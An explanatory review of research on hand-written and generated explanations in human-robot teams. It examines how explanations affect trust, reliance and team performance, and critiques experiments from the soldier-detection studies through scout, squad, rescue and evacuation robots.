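# Hand-written explanations in human-robot teams: what they achieve and where they stop working

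## Trust, reliance and the kinds of explanation a robot can give

In research on human-robot teams, hand-written explanations are sentences, written by people before a task begins, that explain a robot's decisions or errors to its human teammate. A typical one warns the teammate that the robot's camera sometimes misses people. Interest in machines that explain themselves goes back to expert systems, programs that reasoned from rules and logic. Explanations are more pressing for robots because their sensors are imperfect and a person often has to act immediately on what they report. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) notes that robots can strain teams searching hazardous environments by making mistakes and by appearing to pursue priorities that conflict with the team's interest.

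Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, built a simulated mission around this problem. A person and a scout robot search eight buildings in a foreign town. The robot first scans each building with a weapons sensor, a camera and a microphone, then declares it safe or dangerous. The person then decides whether to put on protective gear before going in. The gear takes about 30 seconds to put on and another 30 to take off. If the person enters a dangerous building without it, they die and the team has to search the whole town again. In one version of the mission, the camera is faulty and misses gunmen, so the robot declares some dangerous buildings safe, and the person discovers these errors by going in.

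### What the terms mean

A machine's reliability is the share of its decisions that are correct. A robot that judges seven of the eight buildings correctly has a reliability of 87.5% on that mission.

Trust is the teammate's belief that the robot will do its part well, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that work on robots and AI advice still cites, defines it more carefully as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the machine's output instead of one's own judgement. A teammate who walks into the cafe without gear because the robot called it safe is relying on the robot, even if they feel uneasy. Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance. People may not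 use an aid they trust because they have no time to switch it on, or because using it takes more effort than it saves.

Compliance is the share of a robot's recommendations that its teammate follows. Some researchers define compliance and reliance differently. In research on alarms, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, use compliance for acting when an alarm sounds and reliance for not acting while it is silent. A drop in reliance in an alarm study may therefore mean something different from a drop in reliance on a scout robot.

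Parasuraman and Riley (1997) gave the field its terms for two errors in relying on machines. Misuse is relying on a machine when one should not, and disuse is failing to rely on it when one should. Lee and See's examples include a case of misuse on the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse occurred in some paper mills, where operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. According to Parasuraman and Riley, frequent false alarms are a common cause of disuse.

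Calibrated trust rises and falls with how reliable the machine is in the case at hand. A teammate can judge the robot correctly on average and still misjudge it in a particular case. Lee and See therefore add the idea of specificity. Trust has high functional specificity when a person trusts the weapons sensor but doubts the camera, and high temporal specificity when it follows changes in the machine's capability from moment to moment. An explanation that names the faulty camera is in effect an attempt to make trust more specific.

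### When more trust helps the team and when it hurts

Suppose the robot is right about 80% of buildings and the teammate, judging alone, is right about 60%. The teammate cannot tell the robot's good calls from its bad ones, and so follows the robot in some fraction *r* of cases without regard to which calls are correct. The expected share of correct decisions is

0.8*r* + 0.6(1 − *r*).

If a robot is right 80% of the time and its human teammate 60%, and the teammate follows the robot half the time, the team is right 70% of the time. An explanation that raises trust, so that the teammate follows the robot 90% of the time, brings the team to 78%. If instead the robot is right 60% of the time and the person 80%, the same increase in trust lowers the team from 70% to 62%.

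The machine's reliability means little unless compared with the person's own. Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) state in *A Framework of Automation Use* that a rational person relies on an aid only when doing so maximises gains or minimises losses. The losses from relying on the aid and from ignoring it can differ. In the scout mission, wearing the gear adds a minute per building. If starting the town again takes ten minutes, wearing the gear saves time on average whenever the chance of hidden danger exceeds one in ten. A robot whose "safe" calls are right 85% of the time is therefore not reliable enough for the person to go without the gear.

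A person who can tell good recommendations from bad ones makes better decisions than someone who always follows an AI system or always overrides it. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a system that gives ten yes-or-no recommendations, seven of them correct. Someone who follows all ten gets 70% right, and someone who overrides all ten gets 30%. Someone who follows seven and overrides three gets every decision right if those three are the system's mistakes, but only 40% right if all three were correct recommendations. The same amount of reliance can therefore lead to anywhere from 40% to 100% correct decisions.

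Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turned this into a way of scoring experiments. They count reliance only where person and machine disagree:

γ = Pr(*a* = *y*ᴬᴵ | *y*ᴬᴵ ≠ *y*ᴴ),

where *a* is the final decision, *y*ᴬᴵ the machine's recommendation and *y*ᴴ what the person would have chosen alone. (Plain compliance has no such filter. A teammate who would have judged the cafe safe anyway still counts as following the robot.) They then compare the score that people achieved with two ideals. One is the best score that a perfectly rational decision-maker could reach by choosing between the two recommendations case by case. The other is the best score such a decision-maker could reach while following the machine exactly as often as the real people did. The gap between the two ideals is the loss from relying too much or too little, and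 whatever gap remains between the more restricted ideal and the real score is the loss from following the machine in the wrong cases.

People with an AI adviser often do better than they would alone but worse than the AI would alone, which suggests that they follow it too little. Yet in several such experiments, most of the lost performance came from people accepting wrong recommendations, which is over-reliance under the usual definition. Guo and colleagues avoid this contradiction by treating how often people follow the AI and how well they choose when to follow it as separate problems. An explanation might fix one without affecting the other.

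### Four outcomes that can move separately

Experiments on explanations measure one or more of trust, felt understanding, reliance and team performance. There is poor evidence for nearly every step from one to the next, namely that people who understand the robot trust it properly, that those who trust it properly also rely on it properly, and that proper reliance helps them do the task well.

People's sense that they understand a robot is the easiest outcome to improve. Researchers aim for transparency, the extent to which a person can see what a robot perceives, intends and reasons, but many measure only whether people feel that they understand. Wang and colleagues asked participants to rate statements such as "I understand the robot's decision-making process". In the first round of their study, a robot that reported the readings of two sensors scored higher on these ratings than one that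 gave no explanation, but trust, mission success and correct decisions did not change significantly. The researchers thought this was because participants who doubted the camera still could not tell whether a given building held a gunman.

An explanation can make people rely more on an AI adviser while their judgement gets worse. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022), 121 people decided on 12 loan applications with an AI adviser that was wrong about four of them. Participants who also saw the predicted financial outcome of each choice tended to follow the adviser more, especially where it was wrong. This pilot study's result is preliminary, but measuring only reliance would have made the explanation look like a success.

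People can even rely more on a source they trust less. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted human experts more than AI systems but relied more on the AI systems, because asking an expert had social drawbacks that asking a machine did not. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people followed AI advice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. They conclude that researchers cannot judge this ability from trust ratings.

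Most of that work concerns advice on a screen. A recent experiment at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory comes closer to working alongside a machine. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) put 17 Army aviators through four five-minute trials on a simulator. Each aviator had to monitor systems, handle communications, track a target and manage resources at the same time, and could hand any of these tasks to automation. The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two. The aviators filled in a questionnaire about their general trust in technology at the start and another about this automation after every trial, while the software logged their actions. The study defined reliance as the time that automation stayed switched on, and compliance as switching it on after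 a prompt.

The aviators used the automation about equally at both levels of reliability. Those who trusted technology more in general also reported more trust in this automation, but neither questionnaire predicted how long the aviators left it on, whether they switched it on unprompted or whether they accepted a prompt. The aviators handed over tracking and resource management more readily than the other two tasks, and they accepted prompts more often when their workload was high.

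Greater use of the automation also went with higher scores, about one point for each additional 10% of use. The aviators chose when to switch it on, though, so this is weaker evidence of cause than a comparison between assigned groups would be. With only 17 people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate link between trust and use. The gap between 70% and 90% is also narrow, and Ranes and colleagues suggest that both levels may have seemed good enough. They may in fact have been good enough, because someone doing four tasks at once may do worse than 70% on whichever one is getting no attention. By the arithmetic above, it then makes sense to use the automation at either level. Nobody in the experiment received an explanation, so we can't tell from it whether one would have changed what the aviators did. It does show that a trust questionnaire alone would have revealed little about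 what they did.

### Three ways to produce an explanation

A robot's designers can write its explanations in full, write them with gaps, or leave their content to be worked out during the task. The table gives one message in each form, with illustrative wording modelled on the scout mission.

| Kind | Message at the cafe | What can change at the next building |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed text | "I think the cafe is safe. My camera sometimes misses armed people." | The verdict, but not the explanation |
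| Template | "I think the cafe is safe. I am 78% confident about this assessment." | The verdict and the number |
| Generated | "I think the cafe is safe, mainly because my microphone picked up a friendly conversation. My camera found nobody, but it misses gunmen three times in ten, so that counted for little." | The verdict, the reasons and their order |

Hand-written explanations, in the strict sense, are fixed text. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, describe them as "static, manually created". Designers can check every sentence in advance, and experimenters can be sure that all participants read the same thing. But the warning about the camera is equally true at the cafe and at the doctor's office, so it may persuade the teammate to wear the gear more often but doesn't help them choose where to wear it.

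In a template, people write the sentence and the robot fills the gaps from its current calculations. The 78% figure comes from the probability the robot assigns to the building being safe. When a working microphone contradicts the faulty camera, that probability drops, which gives the teammate a reason to doubt that particular judgment. Wang and colleagues call their explanations automatically generated, which is fair for the numbers and sensor reports but not for the template sentences around them. The robot takes the numbers and reports from its POMDP, a mathematical model for choosing actions when the true state of the world is hidden.

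In a fully generated explanation, software also selects the reasons, and a learned system may write the wording too. This gives the most freedom to fit the explanation to the case. But a fluent explanation may not match the considerations that produced the decision, and a reader cannot see the mismatch. An explanation is called faithful if it matches those considerations.

An explanation given after an error comes too late for the decision it concerns, and in the scout mission the teammate may already have had to restart. It can still affect the next decision by showing that the fault lies in the camera and not in every sensor. But it can also serve as an excuse and restore trust that the robot has not earned.

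An explanation given with each decision arrives when the teammate can use it. If its content varies with the case, it can also help the teammate tell good decisions from bad ones. But reading it takes time and attention, eight times per mission. Natarajan, Xue and colleagues (2023) argue that constant explanation is unnecessary and can overload people, and they propose a robot that estimates its user's trust and preferences to decide when to explain.

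Explanations given before the task take the least attention, since the teammate reads them once with nothing else to do. They can correct a person's general idea of how often a machine errs and under what conditions, but the teammate has to recognise those conditions unaided when they come up. In early experiments, people read a hand-written explanation before searching photographs for camouflaged soldiers with the help of an imperfect detector.

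## Experiments in which people were told beforehand why a machine errs

Mary Dzindolet of Cameron University in Oklahoma ran these experiments with colleagues at Appalachian State University and the US Army Research Laboratory. The participants were students, and the photographs showed the terrain of Fort Sill, a nearby Army post. The machine was a computer program the researchers called a contrast detector.

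### The soldier-detection task

Each student looked at about 200 slides on a computer screen, for about three quarters of a second each. Roughly half contained a single soldier, camouflaged to varying degrees, and the rest showed only terrain. After each slide, the student decided whether a soldier had been there and rated their confidence.

Dzindolet and colleagues (2001) report that they also told the students the detector was a routine that rapidly scanned the photograph for contrasts suggesting a human being. If the scan indicated that a soldier was probably there, the word "present" appeared with a red circle. Otherwise, "absent" appeared with a green one. The description did not cover what might fool the detector.

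In experiments from 1999, the students gave their own answer on each slide before seeing the detector's. After the last slide, some of them learned how many errors they and the detector had made. The researchers then offered 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for every correct answer in ten randomly chosen trials. They measured reliance by having each student choose whether the payment would depend on their own answers or the detector's. The students also had to write down why they chose as they did.

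Each student made one choice for all ten trials, so they could not use the detector on the slides it handled well and ignore it on the others. The sensible choice depended only on whether the student or the detector made fewer errors, and students who had seen both error counts already knew this.

Most students still made the worse choice. Of those who had learned that the detector did far better than they did, 81% chose their own answers. In a related experiment by Moes and colleagues, also from 1999, 67% of students ignored a detector that had made half as many errors as they had over 200 trials.

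### High expectations and visible errors

In one experiment, students expected the detector to make fewer errors than a person. The researchers told half of the students that they would see the detector's decisions and the other half that they would see a previous participant's. They warned everyone that this help was imperfect, then asked how many errors to expect over 200 trials. The average guess was about 14 for the detector (93% accuracy) and about 46 for the person (77%). Some earlier research had found that people expect little of automation, so this optimism may not hold for every machine or every period.

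It's odd that students who thought so well of the detector refused to be paid by its answers. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies that help explain why. The participants were again Cameron University students looking for soldiers in slides of Fort Sill. At first they considered the detector trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable detectors, unless they had been told why the detector might err.

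The proposed mechanism starts with the students' high expectations of the detector. One that makes 20 errors in 200 trials does much better than they expected of a person, but worse than they expected of a machine. They therefore take each error they notice as evidence that something is wrong with the detector, and their trust falls further than its record justifies. An explanation given in advance supplies a cause for the errors, so students can attribute a mistake to, for instance, a shadow shaped like a person and still think the detector is generally sound.

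The task itself probably made the detector look worse than it was. A student who gets no feedback on individual slides can only compare the detector's answer with their own. Suppose, with invented figures, that the student is wrong on 20% of slides and the detector on 10%, and that their errors are unrelated. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, which happens on

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%

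of slides. A student who is sure of their own answers would count 52 errors by the detector in 200 trials, when it really made 20. On more than two thirds of those 52 slides, the detector was right.

Later work on how trust changes from one trial to the next gives this account some support. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people looked at a series of images and then tried to pick out the ones they had seen. In each of 40 trials they answered alone, received a recommendation from an automated aid, answered again and rated their trust. When the aid failed, their trust fell more if their own first answer had been right, as expected if errors that are obvious to the user do the most damage, but the difference was marginal. Wang and colleagues also cite a 2013 robot experiment by Desai and colleagues, in which early drops in reliability lowered trust much more than later ones.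 That would make sense if people start with high expectations and revise them at the first failures.

Experiments by Lee and Moray in the early 1990s also suggest that errors do not always change what people do. Participants ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for two hours a day over three days. They could operate each of three subsystems by hand or leave it to automation, and one subsystem failed periodically. Participants rarely switched a subsystem between manual and automatic control within a session, even after a failure. Switching may have seemed like too much trouble, or they may have had no reason to think they would do better by hand.

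Distrust was also only one of the reasons students gave for relying on themselves. In one of the 1999 experiments, 23% wrote that they trusted the detector less than themselves. When students learned that they and the detector had made about the same number of errors, 71% wrote that switching would not earn them more, which is true but gives them no reason to prefer their own answers. Others felt morally obliged to be paid for their own work. Among students helped by a person, 44% gave such a reason, compared with 17% of those helped by the detector. People can misjudge their own motives, but explaining the detector's errors has no obvious bearing on whether it is fair to take money for its answers.

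### What the explanation changed

In the 2003 article, Dzindolet and colleagues found that students who were told why the detector might err trusted it more and relied on it more, "even when the trust was unwarranted". This happened whether the detector was better or worse than the students were.

This is less surprising given that the explanation gave the reason a detector errs but not how often it does. Shadows could fool one detector on 5% of slides and another on 35%, and both could come with the same explanation. The student's choice depended only on the error rate, so the explanation contained no information that could have raised reliance on good detectors and lowered it on bad ones.

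To work out the effect on payment, suppose the student errs on 20% of slides, the better detector on 10% and the worse one on 30%. Suppose also that the explanation raises the share of students who choose the detector from 20% to 50% for both detectors. All these figures are invented.

| | Pay for own answers | Pay for detector's answers | Average pay without explanation | Average pay with explanation |
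|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better detector | $4.00 | $4.50 | $4.10 | $4.25 |
| Worse detector | $4.00 | $3.50 | $3.90 | $3.75 |

The explanation earns students 15 cents on average with the better detector and costs them 15 cents with the worse one.

Such an explanation may still be useful in practice, because organisations usually try to buy machines that outperform the people they assist. If nine detectors in ten are of the better kind, the explanation in this example raises average pay by 12 cents. Any message that increased people's reliance on machines as much, even a false one, would produce the same gain. Students who always followed whichever made fewer errors, themselves or the detector, would earn $4.50 with the better detector and $4.00 with the worse one. In both cases, that is more than they would earn with the explanation.

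In the 1999 experiments, students who knew the error counts mostly ignored them, although the counts were all they needed. In 2003, an explanation changed what students chose even though it had no bearing on which choice paid better. The students seem to have decided without comparing two error rates. They may instead have asked themselves whether the detector was dependable in general, and a mistake looks less like a sign of general unreliability when its cause is known.

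The measure also could not detect one possible benefit of the explanation. A person who knows that shadows cause the detector to err could in principle trust it on open ground and doubt it among trees, which is the specific kind of trust that Lee and See recommend. Participants could not show this because they made a single choice about ten random trials. The finding that trust rose indiscriminately therefore applies only to trust in the detector as a whole. An explanation might do more good where people decide case by case, though they would still have to spot the shadows themselves, with only three quarters of a second to do so.

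### Whether people relied on the detector too little or too much

An explanation that makes people rely more on a machine is most useful where they rely on it too little, as the students in the 1999 experiments clearly did. Dzindolet and colleagues argue in the 2001 report that this was because the students had answered before they saw the detector's verdict. In another experiment students saw the verdict first, and the researchers concluded that those students relied on the detector too much. If this is right, an explanation that raises reliance would worsen over-reliance in the scout robot's teammate, who also hears the verdict first.

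However, the evidence for over-reliance is weaker than it looks. The detector in that experiment was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the group, and the students knew the figure. Their probability of error was 0.27 when the detector was wrong and 0.13 when it was right. The researchers took the first number as a measure of misuse and the second as a measure of disuse, and concluded that misuse was more common.

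But this comparison gives the same result for anyone who pays any attention to the detector. Suppose that a student copies the detector on a fraction *r* of slides and otherwise judges alone, with an error rate of *e*. Then

Pr(student wrong | detector wrong) = *r* + (1 − *r*)*e* 

Pr(student wrong | detector right) = (1 − *r*)*e*.

The first exceeds the second by *r*, so it is larger whenever *r* is above zero. The researchers derived their figures from signal detection theory, not from a plain count of errors. If we treat the figures as ordinary error rates, *r* is 0.14 and *e* is about 0.15, which would mean the students copied the detector on only about one slide in seven.

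Copying the detector on one slide in seven was far too little for students whose detector was right 90% of the time, who would have made fewer errors by copying it on every slide. It was too much for students whose detector was right 60% of the time, because they did better alone. The researchers found the same pattern at all three levels of reliability, so students seem to have relied too little on the good detector and too much on the poor one. Showing the verdict first may well encourage people to follow it, but these figures don't show that it makes them follow it too much.

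Better evidence of over-reliance comes from people who were busy. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave participants three flight simulation tasks to perform at once and automated one of them, a monitoring task. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, participants trusted it too much, whether it was right 87.5% of the time or only 56.25%. When its reliability alternated between these two levels every ten minutes, they monitored it properly. Participants who had only the automated task did not over-rely on it either. These results don't fit the account in which a user notices an error and stops trusting the machine, because a person with two other tasks may never notice the error. An explanation meant to protect trust would not help such a person and might do harm.

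How danger affects people's reliance is even less certain. The soldier-detection students stood to lose a few dollars in coupons. In interviews mentioned in the 2001 report, Gulf War soldiers said they had turned off their automated systems, which led the researchers to suggest that disuse may be the bigger problem in combat. But they also predicted that larger rewards and penalties would have reduced disuse among the students, and they called for experiments in more combat-like conditions.

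### How the finding became a claim about team performance

Robotics researchers used the 2003 article as their main evidence that hand-written explanations work. *Building Trust in a Human-Robot Team with Automatically Generated Explanations* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2015) states that explanations can help an automated system keep people's trust when it makes an error, and cites the soldier-detection studies as evidence that hand-crafted explanations make a machine's decisions transparent.

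Wang and the same two colleagues published two papers on robot explanations in 2016, and the abstracts describe the earlier evidence differently. *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* says that hand-crafted explanations can "help maintain trust" when a system is less than 100% reliable, while *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations* says they can help "maintain effective team performance" under the same condition. Both abstracts refer to "studies", but for hand-crafted explanations both papers cite only the 2003 article. *Is It My looks?* (Wang, Pynadath and colleagues, 2018) says that hand-crafted explanations provide transparency and improve trust.

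"Maintain" is a fair description of what happened to trust, because students who received no explanation lost trust in the detector after it made errors, and students who received one trusted it more. Dzindolet and colleagues draw conclusions about trust and reliance, but they do not conclude that student and detector performed better together. The result also gives a reason to doubt the claim about performance. If an explanation raises reliance on a machine that is worse than its user, the pair should perform worse, as the coupon example shows.

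Wang and colleagues are more careful in the body of both papers. They point out that students received the explanation before they began and that it wasn't designed to help them judge when to trust the detector. They compare it to an excuse and warn that it can lead people into the "pitfall" of trusting an unreliable machine more. Someone who read only the abstract about team performance would think much better of hand-written explanations than the researchers seem to.

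The difference affects what later explanations should achieve. The stated goal in both 2016 papers is a method that automatically generates explanations with the same impact as the hand-crafted ones. If that impact is a rise in trust regardless of whether the machine deserves it, a generated explanation that matched it would be a failure. The experiments in both papers also measured whether people made correct decisions and completed their missions, which is a higher standard than raising trust.

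The 2003 studies also used a decision aid rather than a robot. It classified photographs and answered "present" or "absent". It did not move, choose what to look at next or weigh the student's safety against the time available. Its errors had one kind of source, the photograph, which a sentence can describe reasonably well. The scout robot can be wrong because of its camera, because it overestimates how good its camera is, or because its designers gave too much weight to speed. It is reasonable to expect people to forgive a robot's errors more readily too if they know the cause, but the 2003 studies did not test this.

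### Later tests of advance information

Later experiments have mostly changed what people learn beforehand instead of repeating the 2003 explanation. One alternative is to tell them how often the machine is right. Bliss and colleagues had already shown in 1995 that this can help with alarms. People who have heard several false alarms tend to ignore the next one, but telling them how trustworthy the alarm was reduced this tendency.

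Knowing a machine's accuracy is of limited use to people who don't know their own. In three experiments reported in *Adapting to the algorithm*, Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022) told participants how accurate an algorithm was and gave them training and summary feedback from which they could judge their own skill. Participants who could make this comparison tended to rely on the algorithm selectively, instead of always using it or always ignoring it.

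This is a better outcome than the 2003 explanation produced, and it seems at odds with the 81% of students who knew that the detector was superior and still turned it down. Timing may explain some of the difference. Those students learned the error counts only after they had spent 200 trials forming an opinion of the detector. In a follow-up experiment in 2000, Dzindolet, Beck and Pierce told students about the detector's superior performance after every trial, at the end, or both, and found that this reduced disuse. Students are also known to overestimate their own ability, which is harder to do when they get frequent feedback.

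Another approach is to let people find the machine's weaknesses for themselves. In *To Err Is AI!*, a study with 234 participants, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) tested whether critically evaluating an AI system's performance in a debugging exercise would help people learn when to rely on it. The exercise did not improve participants' judgement of when to follow the system, and they relied on it less. The researchers suggest that seeing the system's weaknesses early may have put people off.

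Learning about a machine's errors in advance raised reliance in 2003 and lowered it in 2024. The two results may be compatible, because the comparison groups differed. The students in 2003 saw the detector make errors whether or not they received an explanation, so the explanation could only change how they interpreted those errors. The debugging exercise in 2024 may have made people notice errors they would otherwise have missed. An advance warning could give people a reason to excuse the errors they notice and also make them notice more errors.

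If this is right, the effect of a warning depends on how visible the errors would have been without it. In the scout mission, errors are very visible because a wrong "safe" call can be fatal. The teammate would soon discover most of what a warning about the camera could tell them about these errors. The warning would then probably work as it did for the students, by raising trust in the robot after a failure whether or not the robot deserves it.

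## Experiments in which a robot spoke prepared explanations during the task

An explanation given during a task, unlike a warning read beforehand, can refer to what the robot has just done. In most of the experiments below, researchers planned the robot's actions and wrote its reasons in advance, so they could match each reason to the event it explained. Most of the robots sent typed messages or showed icons on a screen, and few spoke aloud.

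### The robotic squad member

The US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Central Florida ran a series of experiments on the Autonomous Squad Member, a simulated ground robot that travels with an infantry squad. The robot communicates more through icons than sentences, but designers chose the icons and their meanings before the task, so its explanations have much in common with hand-written text.

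The researchers sorted the information a robot could show into three levels. Level 1 covers the robot's current state, goals and plans. Level 2 adds the reasons for its choices, and Level 3 adds the predicted outcome and how uncertain that prediction is. They predicted that each added level would improve people's situation awareness, which is their understanding of what is happening around them, what it means and what will happen next.

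Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, gave each of 45 college students one of three displays. The simplest showed only the condition of the robot's battery, sensors, mechanics and communications. Another added coloured zones to the map, such as red where the enemy might fire shells and green where the ground was easy to cross. The fullest also showed how certain each zone was and what condition the robot would be in at the end. The zones showed facts about the surroundings from which a student could work out why the robot was doing well or badly. They did not show the robot's reasoning, because the robot was an icon that followed a fixed path and did no reasoning.

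These results are weak evidence that showing reasons builds trust. On one questionnaire, trust rose only among students who had the zones without the forecasts, from 57.2 points to 60.7. The difference between the groups' trends was barely significant (p = 0.045), but no two groups differed significantly, and there was no such effect on a second questionnaire. The groups' average trust already differed by up to 7 points before the task, about twice the largest change in any group during the task.

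The evidence on understanding is no stronger. When Boyce and colleagues asked why the robot's resources had dropped, students who had the zones without the forecasts scored 86%, and students without zones scored 31%. But the simplest display did not contain the answer, so the researchers left this question out when they compared all three groups. On the four questions they compared, the groups scored 78%, 78% and 76%.

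Later work on the same robot was more encouraging. *Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2016) found that people trusted the robot most, and were most aware of the situation, when it showed its plans, its reasons and the outcomes it predicted. In *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen, 2017), 60 people monitored the robot while also looking out for threats, and fuller displays again increased trust and awareness without adding to people's workload. The two papers may well report the same experiment, since the Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019) describes the next experiment as the third and last in the project.

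In Wright, Chen and Lakhmani's *Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction* (2020), participants looked for targets while watching a simulated squad of soldiers and a robot move through a training course. The soldiers always responded correctly to events along the course, but the robot sometimes misread an event and did the wrong thing. The researchers varied how reliable the robot was and how much it explained, and each participant saw every combination.

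Even the less transparent robot always showed what it was doing, why, and what it expected to happen. The more transparent version added the logic behind its decisions. The experiment therefore compared two levels of explanation, and we can't tell from it how either compares with no explanation.

Trust depended mainly on whether the robot made errors. After people saw an error, they rated the robot as less reliable even if it made no more errors. These ratings slowly recovered, but people remained less confident in their own assessments of the robot. The added logic also raised trust when the robot was collecting or filtering information. Neither transparency nor reliability affected situation awareness, workload or how well people detected targets.

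The target scores are a poor test of whether explanations help teams, because finding targets was the participant's own job and the robot's reasons concerned the robot's actions. Participants were there to watch and evaluate, so they had little chance to use a better understanding of the robot to improve the result. The scores do suggest that the extra detail did not distract people much.

The result still contrasts with the programme's earlier work. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), which summarises that work, reports that people's task performance consistently improved as the agents became more transparent. But the summary also covers IMPACT, a project in which an agent helped an operator direct several unmanned vehicles. Unlike an onlooker, an operator can use the agent's reasons to make decisions.

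### A rescue robot played by a researcher

Chiou, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Human–Robot Teaming*, gave participants a more active job. Sixty people, mostly young adults, watched live video from a robot searching a partly collapsed building in the video game Minecraft, and marked victims, blocked passages and new openings on a paper plan of the building from before the collapse. They could also exchange typed messages with the robot, which was really a trained researcher behind a wall who replied with prepared phrases. The robot made no mistakes, so high trust in it was appropriate.

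Each person completed two 20-minute missions. In each, four blockages and four unexpected openings gave the robot reason to leave the planned route. The researchers assigned 15 people to each of four conditions:

- **Always explain.** The robot gave its reasons for leaving the route without waiting for a question, and answered further questions.
- **Explain if asked.** The robot gave reasons only in response to questions.
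- **Trained to ask.** The robot followed the same rule, but participants had practised starting the conversation during training. The researchers added this condition because most people in pilot tests asked nothing.
- **Never explain.** The robot still sent updates, such as which room it would search next, but it politely declined to give reasons.

The conditions did not differ significantly in how many victims people located correctly (p = 0.73), in trust or workload, or in map accuracy (p = 0.14), which was the measure of shared awareness. People trained to ask questions asked more, but mostly about the robot's location and progress. Their maps were less accurate than those in the always-explain condition (p = 0.02), but this was one of six possible pairwise comparisons, tested without correction after the overall test found no significant difference. Always explaining did not produce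 significantly better maps than never explaining.

The abstract nevertheless concludes that a moderate level of explanation best supported the team. This comes from a regression on the number of explanations that people received. In the model for map accuracy, the part that depends on explanations is

8.65*x* − 3.80*x*²,

where *x* is the number of explanations. If *x* is a plain count per mission, the curve peaks at 8.65 / (2 × 3.80), or about 1.1 explanations, and the benefit is gone by 2.3. The matching curve for locating victims peaks at 1.0. A "moderate" level would then mean about one explanation in 20 minutes.

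The researchers counted only explanations that answered a "why" question or something close to it, so the reasons that the always-explain robot volunteered did not count. The count therefore depends as much on the participant as on the robot. Someone who never asks why may not be paying attention and someone who keeps asking may be lost, so both would probably do worse than someone who asks once, even if the answers made no difference. For locating victims, the same regression does not support volunteering a moderate amount of information, because the curve falls at first and then rises.

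Chiou and colleagues suggest that explanations did little because people could often see the reason for themselves. For example, a robot that turns back at a heap of rubble has little need to explain why. The groups also differed in their experience with Minecraft, which people in the always-explain condition rated at 3.3 on average on a scale from 0 to 7, compared with 5.7 in the explain-if-asked condition. This difference may have hidden some benefit of volunteering explanations.

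A follow-up at the same university, also in Minecraft, made explanations more necessary. This time participants watched a recorded video in which the robot stopped at certain points, and they had a minute to identify the cause, such as a low battery or a gas leak. One group could question the robot, another had status lights and a live map, a third had both, and a baseline group had neither. The baseline group scored lower on situation awareness than each of the other three, which did not differ from one another. Trust in the robot did not differ significantly between the groups.

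However, part of that awareness score came from identifying the cause of each stop, which the robot's answers and lights often revealed. This information would be valuable in a real rescue, but the higher scores mostly show that people can pass on a diagnosis they were given. They provide little evidence about whether people understood how the robot made decisions.

### Reasons that changed what people did

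In a 2020 experiment, the reasons a robot gave strongly affected people's behaviour even though they contained almost no useful information. For *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues recruited 238 people online to walk through a simulated office. A guide robot first led them to a meeting room by an obviously wasteful route, including a figure of eight around some cubicles. When an emergency then began, a crowd ran one way while the robot pointed the other way and displayed one of four messages. The researchers compared the results with those of an earlier experiment in which the robot displayed no message.

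| The robot's message | Share who followed the robot |
|---|---|
| None (earlier experiment) | 12% |
| A request to follow it | 22% |
| The request, "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| The request, "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| The request, "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

Significantly more people followed the robot when it mentioned the closest exit than when it asked without giving a reason. Adding "because I am a robot" to the request made no significant difference, so the experiment does not show that any reason will do. The two exits were equally far away, so people gained no advantage by acting on the most persuasive reason, which would presumably have been just as persuasive if the crowd's exit had been nearer.

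Nayyar and colleagues measured compliance and evacuation time, but not whether people understood the robot. In a second experiment with 116 people, they replaced the short message about the exit with a much longer one. The longer message did not persuade more people, and it added about 7 seconds to simulated evacuations that usually took little more than half a minute.

In *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot*, Rosenthal and Carter (2020) looked for changes in trust that people might not report. Sixty people played the computer game Snake while a small real robot drove across a map on the table beside them. They had to press a button whenever the robot entered a certain type of square. Someone who trusts the robot can keep their eyes on the game, so the researchers treated faster and more successful play as a sign of trust and reliance.

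Before each of three one-minute runs, the experimenter told half the participants that the robot was "programmed to avoid" those squares. The robot explained nothing, so the explanations resemble those given in advance to the soldier-detection students, except that people heard a new one before every run. They were also misleading, because the researchers had programmed a fixed path for each run, and each participant saw two runs in which that path entered a forbidden square.

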